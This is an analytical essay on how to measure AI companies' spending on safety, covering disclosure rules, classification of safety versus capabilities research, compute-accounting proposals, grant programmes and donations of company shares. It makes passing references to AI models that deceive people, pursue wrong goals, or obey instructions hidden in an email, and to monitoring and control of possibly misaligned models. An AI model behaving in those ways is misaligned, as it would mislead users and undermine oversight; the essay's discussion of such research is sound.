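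The law doesn't require a company to tell the public or the state how much money, staff or compute it gives to safety, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If Google published a safety budget, that prohibition might give readers some reason to trust the number.

The European Union comes closest to asking AI companies what they spend on safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed its general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 8.2 of the safety and security chapter, signatories agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, the code's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The measure lists human, financial and computational resources, as well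 as access to information, which are nearly the same items needed to estimate in-house safety spending.

But the measure requires only that the resources be appropriate to the risk. It sets no minimum and doesn't require signatories to report the amounts. Signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

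The Commission can also request further information it needs to check a company's compliance with the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. It could therefore ask Google how many people and chips it devotes to systemic risk. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets, so the Commission would probably keep the answer confidential unless Google agreed to release it.

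## Deciding which company work is safety work

Even a company that disclosed all its salaries and chip-hours would have to decide which of them to count as safety. Existing estimates use different criteria. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on technical safety, while Anthropic counted computing jobs and left out research that also improves its models' capabilities.

The narrow definition of safety covers research on severe risks from advanced AI. The broad definition adds misuse filters, product safeguards, security and policy staff. A company's publications are an easy way to test how well outsiders can apply either definition, because anyone can read and sort them.

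### Counting publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety publications changed over time.

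OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell. The fall surprised Finke, because people who worry about AI risk generally believe Anthropic does the most for safety. Finke concluded that this reputation dates mostly from 2023 and that a fresh comparison of the companies' output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. Finke also offered a more innocent explanation, that the staff who build products such as Claude Code may have started to publish more.

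The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years come to about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change the company's share for that year by about 17 percentage points. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly overlap.

Rounding the probabilities also loses information. If the model gave ten titles a 40% chance each of being about safety, Finke's method would record no safety publications, while adding up the probabilities would give four. This probably happens most with research that serves both safety and capabilities.

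Finke's own main reservation was that the method counts every item equally. A post on a company's front page is more significant than an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to publish blog posts more selectively than Anthropic does. Finke suggested counting preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors.

Readers of Finke's post on the forum LessWrong raised other problems, including that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had missed. If Anthropic's main site carried 20 research posts in a year, 8 of them on safety, and the alignment site carried 15 more, all on safety, the safety share would be 40% without the alignment site and 66% with it. If Anthropic gradually moved its safety posts to the alignment site, that alone could produce a decline like the one Finke found. Finke accepted the criticism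 and planned a second version.

Another reader noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. Those papers lower the company's safety share without reducing its safety research on Gemini. The reader also thought that no analysis of public data could answer Finke's question, because AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable. Finke had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but the reader said they mostly aren't.

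This last objection is the most damaging, because safety's share of a company's publications can rise with no change in its research. A company with 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, might publish 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the other 90. Safety would then make up 47% of its publications but 10% of its projects. If the company became more secretive and published only 4 of the other 90, safety would rise to 67% of its publications. OpenAI's rising share could therefore reflect more secrecy about capabilities, more safety research, or both.

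One commenter argued that none of the three companies does any safety work that could prevent a catastrophe. By that definition, in-house safety spending is zero. Better counting can't settle this dispute, because it is about which work would be effective. Classifying research by its aim avoids the problem, and official research statistics also include experiments that failed.

Counting citations instead of publications also changes how the companies compare. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI research at five companies and six American universities. After an adjustment for authorship, Google DeepMind had 969 papers and OpenAI had 64, a ratio of 15 to one. But OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Google DeepMind's averaged 72, so the ratio for total citations was only about four to one. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic and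 OpenAI had the most citations, followed by Google DeepMind, and all three were far ahead of the universities. These citation counts are good evidence of the companies' influence on the field but weak evidence of what the research cost, since a paper can be widely cited even if it cost little to produce.

### What the companies' safety papers were about

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published from January 2022 to July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, reviewed the titles and abstracts by hand, and put each paper in the one category that fitted best.

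| Research area | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour in unusual situations) | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, unlearning and deliberately misaligned test models | 11 |
| Total | 80 |

The mapping includes no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and none on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. The second finding is dated, because two years later OpenAI was monitoring its own models, using extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitored.

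The mapping's definition is closer to the narrow definition than to the broad one. It covers technical research on large-scale accidents and misuse, but leaves out work on making models harder to steal and on fixing systems already in use. The mapping also shares a weakness with Finke's count, because Delaney and colleagues could include only published papers. They thought companies had little reason to withhold interpretability research, but that publishing some robustness research could help attackers. If so, interpretability makes up a larger share of the published papers than of the companies' safety research.

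Research on human feedback is the biggest category and the hardest to classify. Counting it as capabilities work would cut the total from 80 papers to 49.

### Work that serves two purposes

Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful, and companies would want it for that reason alone. Delaney and colleagues put it in the same category as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. Debate is meant for AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and in 2024 it was too undeveloped to improve any product. Most analysts would count debate as safety research even under a narrow definition. They would disagree about an experiment that makes a model better at following instructions, and a paper's title often doesn't show which kind of work it describes.

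Interpretability has fewer obvious commercial uses. Still, a tool that shows why a model gave a wrong answer can help engineers fix the model, and many governments have considered rules that would require companies to explain decisions made with AI. Interpretability researchers don't need the largest models, so although interpretability makes up 24% of the papers, it may use a much smaller share of the companies' safety compute.

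The purpose of misuse filters is clear, but the severity of the risks they address varies. The same classifier, running on the same chips, may block both instructions for making a pathogen, which pose a severe risk, and insults, which do not. As with OpenAI's monitoring, designing the filter is research but running it is not.

Security work that protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, reduces a severe risk, because thieves could run a stolen model without any of the company's safeguards. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable property, and the staff who guard them may guard payroll records and customer data too. If an analyst left security out of the company total, a comparison with Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 would count security on only one side, because that figure includes grants for security.

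People have long argued over such cases. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, described one camp that accuses AI companies of doing capabilities research under the name of alignment, and another that thinks good alignment research is impossible without some gain in capabilities. TW123 suspected that people on both sides were often really asking whether someone who does this research is a good person. Estimating safety spending requires a rule for dividing the cost of the research between safety and capabilities, whether or not that question is settled.

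Dividing people's time, as the OECD recommends, doesn't help when a single experiment makes a model both safer and more capable. If the experiment costs $10 million, an analyst can count all, half or none of that, and the only argument for counting half is convenience.

Overlap between safety and capabilities work also affects how much protection the money buys. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the later risk of catastrophe. Gan tested rules that fix safety's share of compute before anyone knows how well the safety techniques will work. Committing early did little harm unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. When it does, some of the money spent on protection also brings the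 danger closer, so two companies with equal safety budgets might not get equal protection.

### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace intuitions about what counts as safety with a measurement. They define "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as progress on safety. If scores on a supposed safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a company can safetywash just by training a larger model and publishing its score.

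The researchers started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of all the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while a very small model from the Qwen family scored −7.56.

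The last step compared those scores with results on safety benchmarks:

**capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation between capabilities scores and safety benchmark scores**

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, here the rankings of models by capability and by safety. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on safety. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one of the rankings lowers it from 100% to 90%.

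Two of the benchmarks measure alignment with human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 multi-part questions, and language models grade the answers. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

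For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. MT-Bench therefore tracked capabilities at least as closely as an ordinary capabilities test. The last column means that companies could predict much of a model's "alignment" score from the compute they had used to train it. An analyst who counted all spending that raises such scores as safety spending would include most of the cost of training large models.

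Ren and colleagues recommend defining safety research as work towards goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities. Defenders of alignment research reply that what a system can do is different from how readily people can direct it. In an unfamiliar situation, a system might keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, and greater capabilities would make that failure worse. Ren and colleagues list this reply among the intuitive arguments they distrust, and answer that current alignment benchmarks don't capture such failures. That is a strong criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't weaken the case for research on those failures.

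The correlations are also a poor guide to what any particular project contributed. Newer cars tend to be both faster and safer in a crash, even though airbag engineers don't work on engines. Similarly, if the companies that trained the largest models also spent the most on safety, the two kinds of scores would rise together even if the research had no overlap. The method also works only for research that aims to raise a benchmark score, which excludes most security work and a good deal of interpretability. The study is convincing as a warning against counting whatever a company calls alignment, but it can't be used to classify each item in a budget.

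### Classifying compute in order to slow AI down

Two proposals from November 2026 try to sort a company's work job by job. Both are meant to slow AI development by limiting the compute companies use to improve capabilities, so they define capabilities carefully and safety only indirectly.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of "capabilities activities" under which limiting them would slow progress even if companies relabelled their work to get around the limit. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these conditions. They prefer a looser definition because it would let companies use their remaining compute for safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information.

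In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They suggest that narrow safety activities could also lose their exemption if the boundary proved too hard to enforce. A company's disclosure would then show no exempt safety research, even if it employed hundreds of safety researchers.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on compute but not for a spending total. Ten theorists at a full cost of $600,000 each add $6 million a year to spending but may use hardly any compute.

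Larsen and Dean classify work in much the same way, counting any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In their invented company, this includes the compute used for customer conversations that the company later trains on, which raises capabilities from 64% to 66% of all compute.

Larsen and Dean's procedure starts with a log of every computing job a company runs. For research jobs, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. Software and human reviewers would sort the jobs, convert the different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute sat idle. The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify them. Larsen and Dean suggest first putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then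 moving it to a channel with more serious legal liability, such as financial reports.

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in that category were going to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. At 5% the chance would be 79%, and at 1% only 26%. These odds assume that a reader could recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which may be optimistic. Larsen and Dean expect that misclassification could happen without anyone lying, since a limit gives staff a reason to describe their work in safety terms.

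Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards should make gaming harder without discouraging companies from reducing risks. The two aims conflict here. A strict default makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it also counts safety research with a side benefit for capabilities toward the same limit as a training run. A company close to its limit might cut that research first.

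The strict default also lowers any safety total derived from the disclosures. A company might use 5% of its R&D compute for pure safety research, 10% for research that serves both purposes and 85% for pure capabilities research. It would then disclose 5% as outside capabilities, while a generous count of safety would give 15%. Anthropic's figure of about 6% is probably low for the same reason.

An analyst shouldn't treat the disclosed figure as a strict minimum either, because "non-capabilities" work, as Westover and Sheffield define it, can include some product development. A company that redesigned its app, for example, could report a larger non-capabilities share without doing more safety work.

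### The total behind the 6% audit error

Larsen and Dean think additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. We can't compare this figure with Anthropic's 6% safety share, which is a percentage of its R&D compute, because Larsen and Dean don't state in the summary of their auditing plan what total their error is a percentage of.

Deciding which work counts as safety work makes a large difference to the estimate. In the paper's hypothetical company, 4% of all compute goes to non-capabilities research. The table shows how far off that 4% could be if all the error came from misclassifying research as capabilities or non-capabilities.

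| If the 6% is a share of | Error as a share of all compute | Possible range for the 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute | 6 points | 0–10% |
| All R&D compute | 4.1 points | 0–8.1% |
| Capabilities research | 3.8 points | 0.2–7.8% |
| Non-capabilities research | 0.2 points | 3.8–4.2% |

The 6% is probably a percentage of all compute, since Larsen and Dean express the split between capabilities and other uses as shares of a company's compute. An error of six percentage points would matter little to an auditor checking whether capabilities had fallen from 66% to 20%, but it would make a safety share of 4% almost meaningless. This reading is an inference, though, so the 6% can't serve as a margin of error for any company's share, including Anthropic's, until it is clear what the 6% is a percentage of.

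### One budget under two definitions

A hypothetical company spends $940 million a year on work that at least some of its staff describe as safety. The costs below include people and compute.

| Work | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and interpretability research | $150m | $150m | $150m |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | $50m | $50m | $50m |
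| Training models to refuse harmful requests | $60m | – | $60m |
| Training models to follow instructions better | $240m | – | – |
| Running misuse filters on customers' conversations | $200m | – | $200m |
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | $100m | – | $100m |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $120m | – | $120m |
| Policy staff | $20m | – | $20m |
| Total | $940m | $200m | $700m |

The broad total is three and a half times the narrow one for the same company in the same year. The most debatable exclusion is training models to follow instructions. The technique began as safety research, but the company uses it mainly to improve a product, so neither column includes it. Including it would bring the broad total to $940 million.

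The two totals would also grow at different rates. If the company's customers sent twice as many messages next year, the filters might cost $400 million, and the broad total would rise to $900 million while the narrow total would stay at $200 million.

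## Company grants and donors who own company shares

Besides funding its own staff and chips, an AI company can pay a university to study alignment, and a donor can fund grants by selling shares in an AI company. An analyst can classify such money as company spending or philanthropy based on which legal entity pays, who decides where the money goes, or which business created the wealth.

This problem goes back to the field's early tallies. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted OpenAI as a company in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. OpenAI created its for-profit business in 2019, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2026). Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in 2017. A tally could count that money twice, first as a donor's grant and again as company spending on the researchers it helped to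 pay.

### OpenAI's Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

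OpenAI ran the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", a former chief executive of Google, but didn't state in its announcement how much each of them paid. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) thanked Schmidt for the support.

OpenAI's nonprofit listed the grants in its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The table groups all 22 of them.

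| Purpose | Number of grants | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment research | 14 | $4,927,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | 1 | $333,333 |
| Education, economic opportunity and other causes | 6 | $1,350,000 |
| Total | 22 | $7,610,333 |

Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received the largest Superalignment grants, $950,000 each. Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania received exactly $150,000 each, so those two grants may have been student fellowships.

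The nonprofit paid for these grants mostly out of its savings. It took in less than $5,000 in contributions in 2024, and its total assets fell from $22.7 million to $14.7 million. In 2023 it received $5.02 million from donors it doesn't name. That is almost exactly half of $10 million, so it could be Schmidt's contribution, but the match may be a coincidence.

The $4.9 million in Superalignment grants that OpenAI's nonprofit paid in 2024 is also about half of the $10 million OpenAI announced. The other half may have gone out later, or Schmidt may have paid it directly. An analyst who adds both figures to a list of Schmidt's donations could count some of the same dollars three times.

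OpenAI chose the research topics and handled the applications, so it was the main decision-maker. Some of the money came from Eric Schmidt, whose wealth is largely from Google shares. He also gives to AI safety through Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit he and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024. It has awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects under a separate AI safety programme. Most analysts would count that programme as ordinary philanthropy.

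The tax return could also mislead a reader about in-house research. Its list of the nonprofit's accomplishments includes deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed for training models on the text of safety rules. But the nonprofit reported only $7.7 million in programme expenses, nearly all of it for grants, so the cost of developing the method must be in the company's accounts.

### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

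The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The fund had $10 million, mainly for new ways to test models and find their weaknesses.

OpenAI's nonprofit paid $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime for an "AI Safety Fund". This was almost certainly OpenAI's contribution to the Forum's fund. If so, the same $1 million is part of both the Forum's $10 million and the nonprofit's $7.6 million. Schmidt and Tallinn reportedly contributed to the fund too, so a total announced by an industry body may include donors' money. Because the fund is pooled, probably no single contributor chose all the recipients.

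*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* keeps this fund and the Fast Grants separate from its $32 million estimate for companies' safety teams, which avoids confusing grants with payroll. The $32 million is a yearly cost, but the two $10 million programmes were each announced once. Adding all three gives $52 million, which overstates one year's spending if the grants were paid out over several years.

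### Newer programmes and free access to models

The companies' grant programmes from 2026 are easier to assign, because the company both pays and chooses the cause. But many have little to do with severe risks from AI.

Anthropic's Claude Corps is a fellowship that places people with nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that at least 400 host organisations each get a $10,000 grant and free use of Claude. The grants total at least $4 million, and Anthropic also pays the fellows. Helping a charity use Claude isn't safety research, so a narrow total would exclude all of this spending.

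In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced $2 million for a research network that studies how AI affects children, which a broad definition of safety spending might include. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and "societal resilience". The OpenAI Foundation also has programmes on young people and on resilience, so a database that lists the giver only as "OpenAI" could easily credit these grants to the wrong body.

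Free access is harder to value than cash, because list prices can be well above the company's own cost, and the benefit to the recipient may be smaller than either. If a nonprofit receives $1 million of model use at list prices but would otherwise have bought only $100,000 of it, it saves only $100,000. American charities report noncash gifts in a separate column on their tax returns, and OpenAI's nonprofit entered zero for every grant in 2024. That column would not include any free access that the company itself gave to researchers.

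Spending on outside assessors is also hard to count. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce secure, on-site access to study its models and safeguards. If a foundation pays the assessors' salaries while OpenAI provides the models, chips and staff support, a grant list will show only the foundation's part. If OpenAI pays their fees, the money is company funding for outside work, and neither a headcount of OpenAI's safety staff nor a list of philanthropic grants will include it.

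### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the same nonprofit under a new name. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the business, and OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion. By the end of that year, the holding was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. A year earlier, its tax return had listed $14.7 million in assets, although it already controlled the company.

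The Foundation has announced several spending commitments:

| Amount | Purpose | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $25 billion | AI resilience, life sciences and curing diseases | No end date |
| At least $1 billion | Several programmes, including those above and work on jobs | About a year, from spring 2026 |
| $100 million | First life sciences grants | Announced in April 2026 |
| More than $130 million | First AI resilience grants | In preparation in 2026 |
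| $50 million | Community nonprofits | 2026 |

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes the $50 million for community groups as part of the $1 billion, so adding the two would count the $50 million twice. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, says the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months but had paid out only several hundred million dollars.

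Only a small part of this money can be traced to AI safety. In 2024, before the restructuring, the nonprofit spent about $6.3 million, or 82% of its grant money, on Superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for AI Safety. In 2025, its grants rose more than fivefold to about $41 million, but $40.5 million of that went to more than 200 community nonprofits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the recipients could use the money however they liked. That leaves roughly half a million dollars for everything else, so the nonprofit's identifiable giving to AI safety fell by at least 90%.

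The 2026 figure is probably much higher. The AI resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and "AI model safety", meaning whether AI systems are truthful, reliable and under human control. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* doesn't divide the $130 million among these areas. An equal split would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, but the real amount could be much higher or lower. Some of the rest would also count under a broad definition of safety. The pandemic work may pay for protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which most people would call biosecurity whether or not AI helped to design the pathogen.

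Zaremba writes that AI companies already invest substantially in model safety, and that the field also needs independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check how companies deploy them. On that plan, most of the Foundation's money would go to work outside OpenAI, separate from the company's in-house safety spending, so it would be correct to count both.

The OpenAI Foundation's place among the donors is less clear. Critics quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy point out that it has essentially the same board as the company. Others have compared it to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies and uses its ownership stake to fund research, but the critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board. Board membership can change, and the OpenAI Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its own board in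 September 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares. A table of companies' in-house spending would exclude the Foundation because it makes grants, and a table of independent donors might exclude it because it controls OpenAI. Combining the two tables could therefore still leave it out.

### Donations of Anthropic shares

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that all its co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that staff have pledged shares "worth billions at current prices" and that the company has committed to matching those donations.

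Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, estimated the wealth of each of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $3.7 billion, or $25.9 billion combined. Their pledge of 80 per cent would be worth about $20.7 billion. Forbes's estimate didn't reflect fundraising talks that reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion. If the co-founders' wealth rose in proportion, the pledge would be worth about $40 billion.

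These are pledges to give to charity in general. Amodei mentions them in a passage on economic inequality and cites the Gates Foundation's health work as an example of what philanthropy can achieve. If the founders gave away $20.7 billion evenly over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive about $104 million a year. Both the 20 years and the tenth are guesses, but if the tenth is right, counting the whole pledge as safety funding would overstate that funding tenfold.

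Anthropic plans to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which would make them much easier for a charity to sell. A listing would also give the pledged shares a public price, which could be far above or below their price when staff pledged them. Shares worth $1 million when pledged might sell for $5 million or $500,000, so a total based on pledges can differ widely from one based on grants even if both are correct.

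Anthropic's matching terms have reportedly become less generous. Early employees could pledge up to half of their shares, and the company would add three times as much. It later offered an equal match on up to a quarter of an employee's shares.

Donated shares often pass through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice on grants. Suppose an employee puts $1 million of shares into such an account, Anthropic adds $1 million, and the account gives the $2 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes it on to researchers. Counting the money at every stage would give a total of $6 million. A count based only on the largest foundations' public grant lists might miss all of it, because these accounts can give anonymously.

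The employee chooses the charity, and Anthropic's match normally goes to the same one. Anthropic is legally the donor of the match, but issuing shares to pay for it slightly reduces every other shareholder's portion of the company, so investors who had no say in the choice bear part of the cost.

Donations of company shares can also overlap with in-house spending. Suppose an Anthropic safety researcher receives $1 million of stock as pay and donates it to a safety nonprofit. Under the OECD's rules, the stock is part of the cost of Anthropic's research, and the nonprofit records another $1 million in research costs when it spends the gift. Both entries are correct because the money paid for two separate pieces of work. But Anthropic's shareholders gave up only $1 million, so an analyst measuring how much wealth the company contributed should count it once.

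### Established donors who may own Anthropic shares

Tallinn reportedly led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz reportedly took part. Neither the size of their current holdings nor any link between those holdings and particular grants is confirmed. Anthropic's share sale will reveal only some of this, since American rules require a company to list the shareholdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of its voting shares.

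If Tallinn sold Anthropic shares to pay for grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the fund's list of grants would look the same. Evaluators would still recommend the grants, and the money would still be Tallinn's to give; only its origin would change. If, purely for illustration, half of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025 came from such sales, a rule based on origin would move about $17 million from the donor total to the company total.

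It may be impossible to determine where a donor's money came from, even with full access to the donor's accounts. A donor with $500 million in Anthropic shares and $500 million in other assets might fund a $20 million grant by selling some of the other assets, but feel able to do so only because the Anthropic shares had risen. Tracing the sale would attribute none of the grant to Anthropic, while dividing the grant in proportion to the donor's wealth would attribute $10 million.

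Any money that Tallinn or Moskovitz invested in Anthropic became part of the company's funds and may have paid for some of its safety research. Any profit they later gave away would be new money for someone else's work. Counting both the safety spending and the donations would therefore not be double counting, even though they involve the same investor.

### Sorting the same money in different ways

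The cases above come out differently depending on how an analyst sorts them:

| Money | Legal giver | Who decides | Origin of the wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Grants paid in 2024 | OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI | Earlier donors, probably including Schmidt |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | The Foundation | A board that mostly overlaps with the company's | OpenAI shares |
| Anthropic employees' donations | The employee or a donor-advised fund | The employee | Anthropic shares |
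| Anthropic's match | Anthropic | Normally the employee | Anthropic shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund grants | The fund or a partner charity | Tallinn, with advice from evaluators | Tallinn's investments, possibly including Anthropic |

To show how much the choice of rule matters, the table uses a hypothetical year with $120 million of such grants. The last three columns show how much would count as company money under each rule.

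| Money | Amount | By legal giver | By decision-maker | By origin of wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company grant programme, half paid for by an outside donor | $10m | $10m | $10m | $5m |
| Foundation with the same board as an AI company | $30m | – | $30m | $30m |
| Shares donated by AI company employees | $20m | – | – | $20m |
| The company's match | $20m | $20m | – | $20m |
| Established donor, half of whose money comes from AI company shares | $40m | – | – | $20m |
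| Total | $120m | $30m | $40m | $95m |

Companies provide 25% of the money under the first rule, 33% under the second and 79% under the third, although the grants and recipients are the same in each case. Any measure of how much the field depends on a few companies will therefore vary with the rule.

The third rule also requires deciding which businesses count as AI companies. Moskovitz made a fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now builds large AI models. If the other half of the established donor's money came from Facebook shares, and Meta counted, the total in the last column would rise to $115 million. If, in addition, the outside donor behind the grant programme had made a fortune at Google, as Schmidt did, the total would reach the full $120 million.

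## Whether in-house safety work should count as funding

In-house safety spending stays within the company. Some people who add up the field's money include this spending with the grants, some leave it out, and others list it separately. There is a serious argument for each practice.

### The case for counting it

A researcher who studies how models deceive people needs a salary and computer chips, whether the employer is Redwood Research or Anthropic. If a grant for this work at Redwood counts as AI safety funding, it is hard to explain why Anthropic's spending on the same work doesn't. McAleese takes this view in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which labels its column of estimated company costs "total funding contribution". McAleese's examples of what the money bought include DeepMind's research on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in an unfamiliar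 situation but pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who compares the field's results with its funding but leaves out the cost of research like this will underestimate what those results cost.

Official R&D statistics include what firms spend on their own research. Ireland's survey of business R&D covers all the R&D a firm carries out in the country, whoever funds it, according to the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (2023). The UK's Office for National Statistics adds up the R&D each sector performs, and businesses performed 66% of the total in 2015. Their R&D is counted even though most of them were hoping to make a profit.

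Leaving out company spending also makes the field look poorer than it is, which matters to a government deciding whether the field needs public money. McAleese's 2023 figures for the three main funds total roughly $80 million, with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adding $32 million for company teams raises that total by two fifths. Company spending probably makes a larger difference now, since Anthropic alone may have spent about $230 million on safety in 2025.

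### The case for leaving it out

McAleese wrote the overview to help readers understand their funding opportunities and to make money less of a barrier for them. A reader with a research idea and no job can apply to work at Anthropic but can't apply for money from its safety budget, so that budget isn't a funding opportunity for them.

Outsiders can't apply for money from Redwood's payroll either, but Redwood first had to persuade an outside funder that its research was worth paying for. In a company, the same management sets the budget, chooses the questions and decides what to publish. OpenAI's leaders could turn down the Superalignment team's requests for compute, and the team had no other funder to ask. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, though this is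 second-hand evidence from a few acquaintances. One of Finke's readers thought many companies were still good about publishing safety research when it was commercially useful.

Some of the spending is commercially useful, which is a reason to leave it out. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data or obeys instructions hidden in an email, so a company that wants to sell to banks has to fix those problems. Carmakers likewise spend money on brakes, and people don't count that as charitable funding for road safety. This argument works well against using the broad definition of safety, but it is much weaker against counting research on risks that no current customer has asked about.

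Some critics deny that safety work inside the companies makes anyone safer. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces a letter to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. Ellen accused the companies of "align-washing", or using alignment research to look safety-conscious so they can avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. In the comments, Ellen called some safety jobs close to ceremonial, because the people in them can't hope to keep up as the models scale, and preferred that companies not hire for them. Ellen would support staff who narrowed the uses a system is designed for, the standard way to make machinery safe in other industries.

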